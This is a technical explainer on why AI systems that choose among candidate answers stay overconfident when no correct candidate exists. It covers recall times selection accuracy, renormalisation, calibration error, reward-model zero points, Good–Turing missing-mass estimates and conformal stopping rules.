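# Confidence when the right answer is not among the candidates

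## Systems that choose among proposed answers

Many AI systems answer a question in two steps. First, a generator proposes a candidate set, such as several attempts at a maths problem or a handful of documents. Then a scorer rates the candidates, and the system returns the highest-rated one, often with a confidence figure. The system can return a correct answer only if the candidate set contains one. Omission is the case in which it doesn't. Most scorers still pick a winner in that case, and the confidence figure will not necessarily be low.

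*When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) describes a system that was asked which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The right answer is Seti I. The system looked up background material before answering, but the lookup centred on Ramesses II, whose own temple stands next door. Confidence is often measured by how many sampled answers agree, and here all five were Ramesses II. More samples would not have helped, since each would have relied on the same wrong material. Comparing the answer with the retrieved text did catch the error, because the text contradicted the answer.

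### Four designs

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest design. A language model writes n separate answers to a problem x, and a reward model, a second model that rates answers, gives each answer y a number r(x, y). The system submits the answer with the highest number. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, write the rule as

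$$\hat{y} = \underset{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_n\}}{\arg\max}\; r(x, y)$$

The rule selects the highest-scoring candidate however low its score is, so it returns an answer even when all eight candidates are poor.

Here the language model is the generator and the reward model is the scorer, but other scorers are possible. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, lists unit tests, majority votes and LLM judges (language models that grade answers) alongside reward models. Choosing by majority vote, which is called self-consistency, needs no second model because the scorer just counts the final answers. Best-of-n also works for agents, programs that carry out a task through a series of tool calls. In the version that *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes, the verifier gives the record of each whole run a single numerical score, and the system ranks the runs by score.

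In verifier-guided search, the verifier scores partial solutions before any answer is complete. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, study a simple form of it called step-level beam search. The generator starts with K partial solutions. The verifier scores them all, the search keeps the best b, and the generator extends each of those in K/b different ways, which brings the number back to K. With K = 64 and b = 8, for example, the search keeps eight partial solutions each round and the generator extends each in eight ways. This repeats until b solutions are complete. Some verifiers estimate the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer, while others rate whether the steps so far are correct. Best-of-n is a special case of this kind of search. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time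 Scaling* (2025) treats the two as one procedure with an adjustable number of steps between calls to the verifier.

Whether the right answer is among the candidates depends a good deal on when the scorer is applied. A scorer applied only to finished answers cannot change what is on the list, and Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* that it does not help when the generator rarely produces a correct solution. A scorer applied during the search can steer the generator towards solutions that plain sampling would seldom reach, but it can also prune every path that would have led to the right answer.

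In retrieval-augmented answering, the design behind the Osireion error, the candidates are documents. A retriever searches a collection for passages that bear on the question, and a language model writes an answer with those passages in its input. In the plain version that Julka tested, the retriever takes the k chunks of text most similar to the question, provided they meet a similarity threshold. A second version matches names in the question to entries in a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them, and follows the links from those entries. In both versions, the retriever generates the candidates. The similarity measure scores them first, sometimes with a reranker, a further model that reorders the passages. The language model then scores them again as it writes its answer, which may rest on one passage and ignore the others.

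In the last design, the system chooses from a list of candidates that a person or a calling program writes, as in a multiple-choice exam. Typed decision models are a commercial form of this design, and *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviews the first studies of them. The best-known typed decision model is Jev, which the company TypeSafe released in September 2026. The caller sends a description of a situation and a set of options, such as four queues for a support ticket, and the model returns probabilities over only those options. If the ticket belongs in a fifth queue, the reply can't express that unless the caller included an option such as "none of these".

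### Nothing right to pick, or the right answer lost

A wrong answer from any of these systems can come about in two ways. In an omission error, the candidate set held nothing right. In a selection error, a correct candidate was there and the scorer preferred another one. Iyengar writes the chance of success as a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{a correct candidate exists}) \times P(\text{it is selected} \mid \text{it exists})$$

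The first factor, recall, is the share of questions whose candidate set contains a correct answer. When the candidates are sampled answers, most papers call it coverage, or pass@k, where k is the number of samples. The second factor, selection accuracy, is how often the scorer picks a correct candidate when at least one is present.

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) reports results that show both kinds of error on Video-Holmes, a set of 1,837 six-option questions that require reasoning about a video. The model Qwen3.5-27B answered each question eight times. At least one of the eight answers was right on 78.8% of the questions, and a majority vote was right on 58.9%. So the right answer was missing on 21.2% of the questions (omission), and the vote failed to choose it when it was present on another 19.9% (selection). When the right answer was among the eight, the vote chose it about 75% of the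 time. Replacing the vote with a strong verifier, GPT-5.6 Sol, which processed the video again before choosing, raised the score to 62.0%. A weak verifier, Phi-3.5-V, scored 51.8%, lower than the majority vote.

Drawing more samples turned omission errors into selection errors but removed few errors overall. With sixteen answers per question, recall rose to 82.5%, while the vote's accuracy was 59.0%. On nearly all the questions that gained a correct candidate, the vote still chose a wrong answer.

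Some papers measure only the second factor. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares selectors only on prompts whose samples include both a right and a wrong answer, on the ground that every selector scores the same on the rest. This is true of accuracy but not of confidence. When all 32 samples are wrong, a scorer that reports 20% confidence is far more useful than one that reports 95%, and a test that excludes such prompts cannot detect the difference.

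The two errors are not always easy to separate. The verifiers in *Selecting or Solving?* sometimes named an option that none of the eight samples had chosen, in up to about 13% of cases for a weak verifier. When that option is right, the verifier has repaired an omission by solving the question itself, and the 62.0% above includes any such answers. In search, if the verifier discards every promising path halfway through, the final list contains no right answer and the failure looks like an omission by the generator, though its cause was a selection error several steps earlier. Yu and colleagues completed the partial solutions from failed searches to see which could still have succeeded, and traced between 77% and 89% of the failures to the verifier's choices.

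Retrieval fits the scheme more loosely, because a model may know an answer that its documents lack. Retrieval benchmarks usually define recall as the share of needed documents that the retriever found. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) gives the example of a question about which tennis player is older, Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin. Of the ten passages supplied with the question, one gives Rubin's date of birth and another gives Sharapova's. A retriever that finds only one of these two has a recall of one half, and the retrieved documents alone are not enough to answer the question. The language model may still answer correctly, because it may have seen both dates in training. But its memory can also be wrong. In some of the errors that Julka collected, retrieval returned nothing and the model answered from memory, giving the same wrong answer in all five samples. A missing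 document therefore creates a risk of error, whereas a scorer that has to choose from a closed list is certain to be wrong if the right answer is not on it.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

Munot's tennis question also shows how much a confidence figure depends on how one asks for it. When Jev had to divide its probability among the ten passages, it gave Rubin's passage 0.93 and Sharapova's 0.07. When Munot asked separately whether each passage supported the answer, the figures were 0.31 and 0.14.

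The 0.93 scores a candidate relative to the others on the list, and the scores must sum to one. If the right option is removed, its share goes to the remaining candidates, so a weak candidate can score high merely because its rivals are weaker. *When No Answer Is Correct (2026)* describes this in models that answer questions about videos. Across six models, confidence in the chosen option stayed close to its usual level after the researchers removed the correct answer.

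An absolute score, like the 0.31, rates one candidate independently of the others. Fadeeva and colleagues define their verifier's score as an estimate of Pr(c = 1 | x, y), where c = 1 means that solution y to problem x is correct. Such scores need not add up to a fixed total. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) collects a model's confidence in each of four options and compares the sum with 100%, which it should equal when exactly one option is right, but the method does not enforce that total. The lack of a fixed total is useful when the right answer is missing, because every candidate can score near zero. Whether they do depends on how well the scorer spots plausible mistakes, and the same paper suggests that it may not spot its own. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer came from the user and as high as 60% when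 it came from the model itself. Keeping only the highest-scoring candidate adds to the problem, because when all the candidates are wrong, the system selects the one the scorer overrates most.

A raw reward is absolute in form because it belongs to one candidate, but it can be any real number. Someone has to convert it into a probability before using it to express confidence.

Agreement among samples requires no scorer beyond a tally. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, defines it as C = n_maj/K, the number of samples that give the most common answer divided by the number of samples. It measures how stable the answer is. That is a fair guide to truth when a model's mistakes scatter, and a poor one when they have a common cause, as they did with Ramesses II. Ding analysed runs by 53 graduate students, who drew 50 samples per question, and found several questions from GPQA,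 a four-option test of graduate-level science, on which every sample from every student who ran them gave the same wrong letter. (A few GPQA questions may have faulty answer keys, as Ding notes, so not every such case is the model's error.)

Ding also compared agreement with two absolute scores on 50 GPQA questions. One was the model's rating of its confidence from 0 to 100. The other, P(True), is the probability the model puts on the word "True" when judging its own most common answer. The rank correlations with correctness were 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for the self-rating and 0.19 for P(True). Fifty questions are too few to rank the three measures with much confidence, but none correlates with correctness strongly enough to rely on alone.

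### Calibration and abstention

A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of answers that turn out right: of all the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, takes the gap in each bin between mean confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

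$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

M is the number of bins, B_m is the set of answers in bin m, and N is the total number of answers. acc(B_m) is the share of answers in bin m that are correct, and conf(B_m) is the mean confidence across all answers in that bin. The best possible score is zero.

A system can have a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) even if its confidence never drops when the right answer is missing from the candidates. Suppose a system has a recall of 80%, meaning that its candidates include the right answer for 80% of questions. It picks the right candidate whenever there is one and always reports 80% confidence. Over 100 questions, all its answers fall into one bin, 80 of them are right, and the ECE is zero. But it also reported 80% confidence in its wrong answers to the 20 questions that had no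 right candidate. The confident-error rate under omission measures this fault. It is the share of questions without a right candidate that the system answers with confidence above a set threshold. With a threshold of 75%, this system's rate is 100%.

A model that is well calibrated when the right answer is on the list may be overconfident when it isn't. Munot gave the decision model Liquid d1 the facts of human-rights cases and ten articles of the European Convention, and asked which article had been violated. The model's expected calibration error was one percentage point on cases with exactly one violated article, but its mean confidence was 0.87 on cases with none.

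The obvious response to low confidence is to abstain, either by declining to answer or by rejecting every candidate. Some selection rules allow this, but the best-of-n rule above does not. Iyengar also analyses a rule under which the verifier accepts or rejects each candidate and the system submits one of the accepted ones at random, or nothing if the verifier rejects them all. His success formula counts the empty reply as a failure, which suits a contest for the most right answers but treats declining as no better than answering wrongly. A retrieval system can apply a threshold to the documents it retrieves. *Grounded Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Drafting of Radiology Impressions Using Case-Based Similarity Search* (2026) describes a system that refuses to draft a report when the most similar past case is not similar enough.

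A threshold depends on the reliability of the score it uses, and one set at 90% agreement would have accepted the wrong answer Ramesses II. Stricter tests can reduce such errors, but they also reject more answers. Julka accepted an answer only when the samples, the retrieved text and the retrieval record all indicated low risk. Of the answers that passed, 91.9% were right, compared with 69.7% of all answers, but only 7.7% passed. This 7.7% is the answering rate, the share of questions a system answers. Papers often call it coverage, a word they also use for the recall of a set of samples. The two can vary independently, since a system may answer every question even when its candidates rarely include the right answer.

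## What a score over a fixed list leaves out

Scores that sum to one over a list of candidates are conditional probabilities. Each is the chance that its candidate is right, assuming that one on the list is. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026), which tests whether a decision model's probabilities are consistent with each other, defines the output as the model's distribution over the options "given that the answer is one of them". When that assumption is false, the scores are too high, and simple arithmetic shows by how much.

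### How 0.30 becomes 0.60

Suppose that exactly one answer to a question is right, that candidate A has probability p of being that answer, and that with probability m the right answer is not on the list. The listed candidates then share a total probability of 1 − m. To condition on the answer being on the list, one divides by that total:

$$P(A \mid \text{the answer is on the list}) = \frac{p}{1-m}$$

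Suppose a question has five possible answers, and the right one has a probability of 0.50. If the generator never proposes it, the other four probabilities add up to only 0.50, so each one doubles when they are rescaled to sum to 1.

| Answer | Probability among all five | Score when T is missing |
|---|---|---|
| T (right) | 0.50 | not listed |
| A | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.10 |
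| D | 0.05 | 0.10 |

A's score is now higher than the 0.50 that the right answer would have had, even though there is no new evidence for A. A system that abstains below 0.55 would have declined to answer from the complete list, but it answers incorrectly from the incomplete one.

Multiplying a score by 1 − m undoes the inflation, but m cannot be calculated from the scores. A score of 0.60 for A could come from a complete list on which A has a probability of 0.60, from the list above, or from a list with m = 0.90 on which A has a probability of 0.06. The four scores are in the ratio 6:2:1:1 in all three cases.

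The formula keeps those ratios fixed whatever else is on the list. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) traces this property to Luce's choice axiom, from choice theory, and notes that people often violate it. In the standard example, a traveller is equally likely to take a car or a red bus. When a blue bus is added, the traveller still drives half the time, but the two buses split the other half, so the ratio of car to red bus goes from 1:1 to 2:1. Decision models can also violate the axiom, because they process all the options together. The formula is therefore only a baseline for them, though in Munot's tests its predictions were within 0.13 of the models' average scores.

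A score can follow the rule without being informative. Feng ran 21 models through 50 consistency tests, some of which remove an option and check the ratios among the rest. The best model scored 83.9 out of 100. A dummy model that ignores the question and gives every option the same probability scored 89.4. When one of four options is removed, the dummy's probability for each remaining option rises from 0.25 to 0.33, as the formula requires.

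### Recall times selection accuracy

When a system has to submit one of its candidates, it can be right only if the candidate set contains a right answer. Let O be the event that the set contains one, so that recall is P(O). Over many questions, accuracy then cannot exceed recall, and Iyengar's product of recall and selection accuracy is exact. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) derives the same product and notes that measuring recall requires the hidden grades. A researcher can compute recall afterwards, but a system in use has no direct way to find out whether O holds for the current question.

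Selection accuracy depends on more than the scorer's judgement. A scorer may return no usable choice. The right answer may also be present in a form that the selector cannot handle, as *Correct but Unselectable* (2026) describes. The product is no longer exact when a scorer can write its own answer, as some of the verifiers in *Selecting or Solving?* did.

Now suppose that recall is 0.7, selection accuracy is 0.9 and mean confidence is 0.9. Of 100 questions, 70 have a right candidate and the scorer finds it in 63 of them. Accuracy is 0.63, so confidence is too high by 0.27. To see where the excess comes from, write r for recall, s for selection accuracy, c₁ for mean confidence on lists that contain a right answer and c₀ for mean confidence on lists that don't:

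$$\text{excess confidence} = r\,(c_1 - s) + (1-r)\,c_0$$

If confidence is 0.9 whether or not the list contains the right answer, the first term is zero and the second is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The whole excess of confidence over accuracy comes from the 30 questions whose lists lack the right answer. Improving the scorer does not remove it. If the scorer picked the right answer every time it was listed, and confidence rose to 1.0, accuracy would rise to 0.70 and the excess to 0.30.

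*What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measures both factors in a system where three copies of gpt-oss-120b work on olympiad mathematics. At each turn, every copy proposes an answer with a confidence figure, and the system selects the most confident. At least one proposal was right in 54.9% of 9,653 turns, and the system picked a right one in 90.6% of those, or 49.7% of all turns. Picking at random would have given 49.0%. The selection rule made little difference because the copies were so alike that only about 11% of turns had both right and wrong proposals. It would matter more with more varied candidates. Across all proposals, mean confidence was 0.79 and accuracy was 0.52, an excess of 27 percentage points. This matches the made-up example by coincidence, but it averages over every proposal, not only the selected ones.

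An average recall can also hide large differences between questions. If each of k independent samples has probability p of being right, recall on that question is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives an extreme case in which p is 0 for half of the questions and 1 for the other half. Average recall is then 1/2 however many samples are drawn per question, but putting the average p of 1/2 into the formula would give 3/4 for two samples.

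### Why good calibration on complete lists does not carry over

Most multiple-choice tests include the right answer in every list. A scorer that is calibrated on such a test is right on a share q of the questions where it reports confidence q. In use, some lists lack the answer, and the product formula applies again at each level of confidence:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid q) = P(O \mid q) \times q$$

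If recall is 0.7 and scores run equally high on lists with and without the right answer, a reported 0.9 is right 63% of the time and a reported 0.5 is right 35% of the time. In a test made up only of complete lists, P(O | q) is 1 at every q, so the test can't show what its value will be in use. It could be higher for high scores than for low ones, which would make the high scores less overstated, but only a test with some right answers missing from the lists can establish that.

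The gap that Munot found with Liquid d1 on human-rights cases also appeared in other tests. Across three decision models and the datasets with suitable lists, expected calibration error was at most 14 percentage points when exactly one option was right. Two of the models answered every list on which no option was right, and their mean confidence on those lists was never below 0.49.

The second set of figures can be misleading because accuracy is always zero on lists without a right answer. Any confidence looks excessive there, even from a scorer that is perfectly calibrated overall. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) warn of this selection effect in a related setting in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*. They compare saved versions of a model from different points in training, using only questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. Pooled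 over the two versions, accuracy on these questions is always 50%, however good the versions are in general. For omission, fairer tests are whether confidence drops when the right answer is missing and whether it matches accuracy over the mix of lists the system handles in use.

Wang and colleagues also offer an explanation for why calibration fails to carry over. Many ways of assigning confidence fit one set of questions equally well, but only some keep working when conditions change. They measure this partly with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On quiz questions from *Jeopardy*, a score based on how much probability the model Marin 8B gave its own answer did almost as well as an estimator trained on the same versions being tested (0.886 against 0.890). On the questions where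 the versions differed, the score fell well behind (0.760 against 0.825). That study varied the model's knowledge, but changing the list of candidates could have a similar effect. A relative score and an absolute score may both be calibrated when the right answer is always on the list, then diverge when it isn't.

### Why one correction for all scores is not enough

One way to correct average confidence is to compare confidence with accuracy on lists like those the system receives in use, then adjust every score by the same rule. In the example with 100 questions, the rule would replace every 0.9 with 0.63, including on the 30 questions without a right candidate. The scores would still not show which lists lack the answer. With a threshold of 0.75, the confident-error rate under omission would fall from 100% to zero, but only because the system would no longer answer anything. With a threshold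 of 0.60, it would still answer everything.

Any correction that uses only the score has this limit, because it gives two lists with the same score the same corrected score. It also depends on recall not changing. If recall fell from 0.7 to 0.5, accuracy would be 0.45, but the corrected confidence would still be 0.63.

Jiang and colleagues tried a flexible version called isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence score with the accuracy observed at about that level, while ensuring that a higher input never gives a lower output. They fitted it on some of the questions and tested it on others. Expected calibration error fell from 0.278 to 0.008, but AUROC stayed at 0.72, so the scores became accurate on average without getting better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In a second experiment, with Gemma 4 31B on mathematics, the error fell from 0.443 to 0.001, although the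 corrected scores had an AUROC of only 0.53. A correction can reach that result by giving nearly every answer the same score, the average accuracy.

The correction had some practical value for the first model, whose raw scores were informative. Before the correction, 75% of the proposals passed a threshold of 0.7, and 59% of those were right. Afterwards, 14% passed the same threshold, and 91% of those were right. Someone choosing a threshold could then read a score as the probability that a proposal was right, at least while recall and the mix of questions stayed the same.

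### What an "other" option has to supply

Adding "none of these" to the list lets the system assign probability to answers outside it, but this helps only if the system can estimate that probability sensibly. In the extreme case above, half the questions always have a right candidate and half never do. If the system gave "none of these" a probability of 0.5 on every question, it would be correct on average but wrong on each question, because the true figure is either 0 or 1. A fixed figure for "none of these" is equivalent to the global correction. The system needs a separate value of m for each question, and that requires evidence that differs between complete and incomplete lists.

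Philosophers of science have worked on the same problem under the name of the catch-all hypothesis, which is the claim that none of the theories so far proposed is true. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, give it a starting probability τ and multiply the probabilities of the listed theories by 1 − τ. This is the renormalisation formula in reverse, and it likewise leaves the ratios between the listed theories alone. They then ask what happens as evidence E comes in. By Bayes' rule, the updated probability of the catch-all is

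$$m = \frac{\tau\,x}{\tau\,x + (1-\tau)\,\ell}$$

where x is the probability of seeing E if no listed theory is true, and ℓ is the probability of seeing it if one of them is. An "other" option therefore needs two inputs: how often the answer is missing in general, and how likely the evidence at hand would be in that case.

In their example, a food inspector assumes that 1% of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. She tests five dishes, and all are positive. If she started with even odds, the careless kitchen is now more than three million times as probable as the careful one, and its score over the two-item list is 0.9999997. But even in a careless kitchen, the probability of five positives in a row is only about 1 in 3,000. This leads her to consider a third possibility, that the test strips are contaminated, which would make every test positive. If she had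 given contamination a starting probability of 1%, it would now be about 98%.

The clue was the poor fit between the evidence and both theories on her list. The normalised score doesn't show this, because dividing by the total leaves only the comparison between the two. Poor fit alone is not conclusive, since any particular sequence of 100 tosses of a fair coin is extremely improbable. It counts against the list only if the evidence would be more probable were the answer outside it. Wenmackers and Romeijn decline to assign a number to either τ or x because, they argue, "none of the above" makes no predictions of its own.

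Developers of a system that answers thousands of similar questions can estimate m, the probability that a list lacks the right answer, more easily than a scientist with one set of theories can, because they can check past lists against the right answers. Suppose recall is 0.7 and the system flags a list when every candidate scores poorly on its own. Suppose also that it flags 60% of the lists that lack the answer and 10% of those that contain it. For flagged lists, m is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.07) = 0.72. For the others, m is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.63) = 0.16. If selection accuracy remains 0.9 in both groups, the system should report a confidence of about 0.25 for flagged lists and 0.76 for the others. The average is still 0.63, as under the global correction, but with a threshold of 0.75 the system now answers 75% of the questions and is right on 76% of those. Its confident-error rate under omission is 40%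 instead of 100%.

The result depends on how well the sign separates lists that contain the right answer from lists that don't. If it appeared equally often on both, m would be 0.30 for every list, and the system would apply the same correction to all of them. One possible sign is low absolute scores. Another is a run of samples that keeps producing new answers, which Good–Turing estimates turn into a probability.

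A language model can also estimate the figure. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), a model gives a probability for each possible answer, including "None of the above". Removing that option from the prompt made confidence estimates worse on every measure, especially for smaller models. The researchers attribute this to the model being unable to list every alternative before it makes the probabilities sum to one.

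One of Feng's tests partially checks such figures without an answer key by replacing an option with "none of the other options" and asking the question again. The new option should receive exactly the probability of the one it replaced (0.50 for T in the first example) if the original list was complete, and more if it was not.

### Reward models trained on comparisons

The scores considered so far at least begin as probabilities. Many reward models have no natural zero point. Their training data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a mark for the better one, and the usual way to learn from such pairs is the Bradley–Terry model. It sets the probability that people prefer answer y to answer y′ at

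$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\bigr), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Rewards of 2 and 1 give a 73% preference for the first answer, as do rewards of 102 and 101, or −8 and −9, because the formula uses only the difference between rewards. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, so adding any constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the fit nor the ranking. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* that, in the cases they can solve exactly, the learned reward contains an arbitrary term c(x), which may differ from prompt to prompt. They set the overall level by requiring the average reward to be zero. This is a convention for comparing reward functions, and it does not make zero the boundary between good and bad answers.

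The training data therefore allow a reward of −8 for an excellent answer to one prompt and a reward of 2 for a useless answer to another. Best-of-n sampling is unaffected, because it uses only the order of the candidates for a single prompt. A rule such as "abstain if the best reward is below zero" is affected, because it relies on the constants that the comparisons leave undetermined. In practice one network computes all the rewards, and its scores may well track quality across prompts to some degree. Developers would have to check that against answers labelled as acceptable or not, because comparisons alone do not guarantee it.

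Turning the rewards into shares of a total does not help either. Softmax, the standard method, raises e to the power of each reward and divides by the sum over the list, so any constant added to every reward cancels and the scores are again relative. If seven wrong answers have equal rewards and an eighth, also wrong, has a reward three points higher, the eighth gets a share of 0.74 however poor all eight are. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, call such a winner the "least bad" option, and they set the zero point by letting labelers reject every answer.

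Philosophers have long debated the same gap between "best" and "good enough" in inference to the best explanation, the rule that one should believe whichever available explanation best accounts for the evidence. In 1989 Bas van Fraassen objected that the chosen explanation may be only "the best of a bad lot". *A Defence of Van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), which van Fraassen co-wrote, adds that the rule needs an extra premise, that no explanation people have failed to think of is as good. The main reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) credits to Alan Musgrave and Peter Lipton, is to accept the best explanation only if it is also good enough in itself, though according to the entry a criterion for "good enough" is still lacking. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, doubts that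 a minimum standard would suffice. Someone who finds a mess in the kitchen and is angry with one flatmate may settle on the plausible explanation that this flatmate made it, without ever thinking of the other flatmate. Davey would allow the inference only to someone with justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, including those that have not yet come to mind.

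## Estimating how much the samples have missed

When a generator answers the same question many times, how often its answers repeat gives some indication of whether new ones will appear. If almost every sample is a new answer, more are probably still to come, but if 100 samples all agree, the next will probably agree too. The probability that the next sample will be an answer not yet seen is called the missing mass, and statisticians have a simple way to estimate it.

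### Counting the answers that came up once

The estimate is the share of samples whose answer occurred exactly once. Alan Turing devised it and I. J. Good published it in 1953, so it goes by the name Good–Turing. With t samples and N₁ answers that occurred once, it is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{N_1}{t}$$

If ten samples split 6, 2, 1, 1 among four answers, two answers occurred only once, so the estimate is 2/10, or 0.2. The estimate is 0 if all ten samples are identical and 1 if all ten differ.

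Removing one sample at a time shows why this works. With ten samples, the removed sample's answer is absent from the other nine only if it occurred once. The share of samples whose answers would have been new to the rest is therefore N₁/t. If answer j has sampling probability p_j, the expected missing mass after t samples is the sum of p_j(1 − p_j)^t over all answers, which is also the expected share of samples whose answer occurs only once in t + 1 samples.

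The count depends on which answers are treated as the same. "Malaga" and "Picasso was born in Malaga" have to go into one group, or nearly every sample will look new.

Small samples give rough estimates. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, state a guarantee that follows from work by David McAllester and Luis Ortiz. If M is the true missing mass, then with probability at least 1 − γ,

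$$|M - \hat{\theta}| \le \frac{1}{t} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{t}}$$

At 95% confidence (γ = 0.05), the margin is about ±0.52 for 100 samples and ±0.05 for 10,000. For ten samples it is larger than 1, so it rules out nothing. The bound has to hold for every possible distribution of answers, so it is often pessimistic. For example, 100 identical samples are good evidence that the missing mass is below about 0.03, because an answer with a sampling probability of 0.97 would come up 100 times in a row only about 5% of the time.

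### A new answer is not necessarily the right one

The missing mass is the probability that the generator's next sample will be an answer it has not yet produced. Even if known exactly, it would not give the probability that the right answer is absent from the samples, because the generator may be very unlikely to produce the right answer.

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.9999 and the right answer with probability 0.0001. One hundred samples will all be the wrong answer 99% of the time, since 0.9999^100 ≈ 0.99, and the estimate of the missing mass will then be 0. That is very close to the true value of 0.0001, but it doesn't help us tell whether the right answer is among the candidates. The estimate would also be 0 for the unanimous wrong answers that Ding found on GPQA.

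The estimate can also be high when the samples almost certainly include the right answer. If a model is right 60% of the time and its mistakes are scattered over thousands of different answers, the estimate will usually be near 0.4, but ten samples will all miss the right answer only about once in 10,000 tries.

Kalai and colleagues apply the estimate to training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, they expect a base model, which has had only its initial training on text, to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The samples in their analysis are true statements, so the missing mass is the share of the truth that the data leaves out. The missing mass has no such link to the truth when the samples are a model's own answers.

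The two probabilities would be equal if right answers followed the same distribution as the generator's samples, so that an answer with a 30% chance of being sampled also had a 30% chance of being right. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) assume this in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* when they derive the ideal form of the method described below.

*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) tested how well the estimate identifies questions with no right answer among the samples. Five models of 4 to 32 billion parameters answered questions from six datasets, giving 50 answers per question (ten to each of five rephrasings). In 29 of the 30 pairs of model and dataset, some questions had no right answer among the 50. The estimate separated these questions from the rest with an average AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. A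 threshold low enough to flag 90% of the questions with no right answer would also have flagged every question that had one.

Two trivia questions answered by Qwen3-8B show how the estimate goes wrong, because it is lower for the question whose right answer is missing from the samples. One asks which European city has the Museum of Bags and Purses. The reference answer is Amsterdam, but the model gave Antwerp 36 times and Madrid 14 times. Neither answer occurred just once, so the estimate is 0. The other asks who directed *The Last King of Scotland* and two other films. The model gave the right answer, Kevin Macdonald, 48 times and two wrong names once each, so the estimate is 0.04.

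The samples contain more information than this one count captures. Azizi trained a detector on questions with known answers, using 15 features such as how much the answers varied within each rephrasing, the sizes of the two largest groups of answers and the share of refusals. Its AUROC was 0.78. When set to catch 90% of the questions whose right answer was missing, it also flagged 54% of those whose right answer was present. Its training data could include other models' answers to the same questions, so it may do worse on entirely new questions.

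### Calibrating when to stop sampling

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers and guarantees how often, over many questions, the set contains a right one. For example, a task might have fixed options and 99 calibration questions with known answers. For each calibration question, one records how poorly the model scores the right option. The threshold is the 90th smallest of these 99 figures. For a new question, the set contains every option that scores no worse than the threshold. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its right option is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls within the first 90, and therefore in the set, at least 90% of the time. This holds however bad the scores are, although bad scores lead to large sets.

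Conformal prediction is hard to apply to free-text answers because nobody can score every possible text, and the right one may not be among the samples. Researchers have applied it to sampled answers by calibrating either how long to keep sampling or when to add a label that stands for every answer the model did not produce.

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, introduced the calibrated stopping rule. Their procedure builds a set one sample at a time:

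1. Draw an answer from the model.
2. Discard it if its quality score is below a threshold λ₂. In their tests, the score was the probability that the model gave the text, adjusted for length.
3. Discard it if its wording overlaps with an answer already in the set by more than a threshold λ₁.
4. Otherwise add it to the set, and stop if a confidence score for the whole set has reached λ₃. If sampling has not stopped, return to step 1, up to a limit of 20 samples.

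The confidence score for the set can simply be the number of samples drawn. Quach and colleagues also tried the highest quality score in the set and the sum of the quality scores.

The three thresholds come from calibration. For each combination on a grid, the researchers run the procedure on questions with known answers and count the sets that contain no acceptable answer. They keep a combination only if such a low count would be unlikely with a true failure rate above the tolerance ε. If the tolerance is 10% and there are 100 calibration questions, a single combination passes at the 5% level with four failures but not with five. Since the grid contains many combinations, the test also includes a correction for trying so many. From those that pass, the researchers choose one that gives small sets and wastes few samples. The guarantee is

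$$P\Bigl(P(\text{the set contains an acceptable answer}) \ge 1-\varepsilon\Bigr) \ge 1-\delta$$

The inner probability is over new questions, and the outer one is over the draw of calibration questions. With ε = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, calibration has at least a 95% chance of yielding thresholds that produce sets containing an acceptable answer for at least 90% of new questions. Papers on conformal prediction call this share coverage, a word also used for recall and for the answering rate. In tests on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, the average failure rate never exceeded the tolerance.

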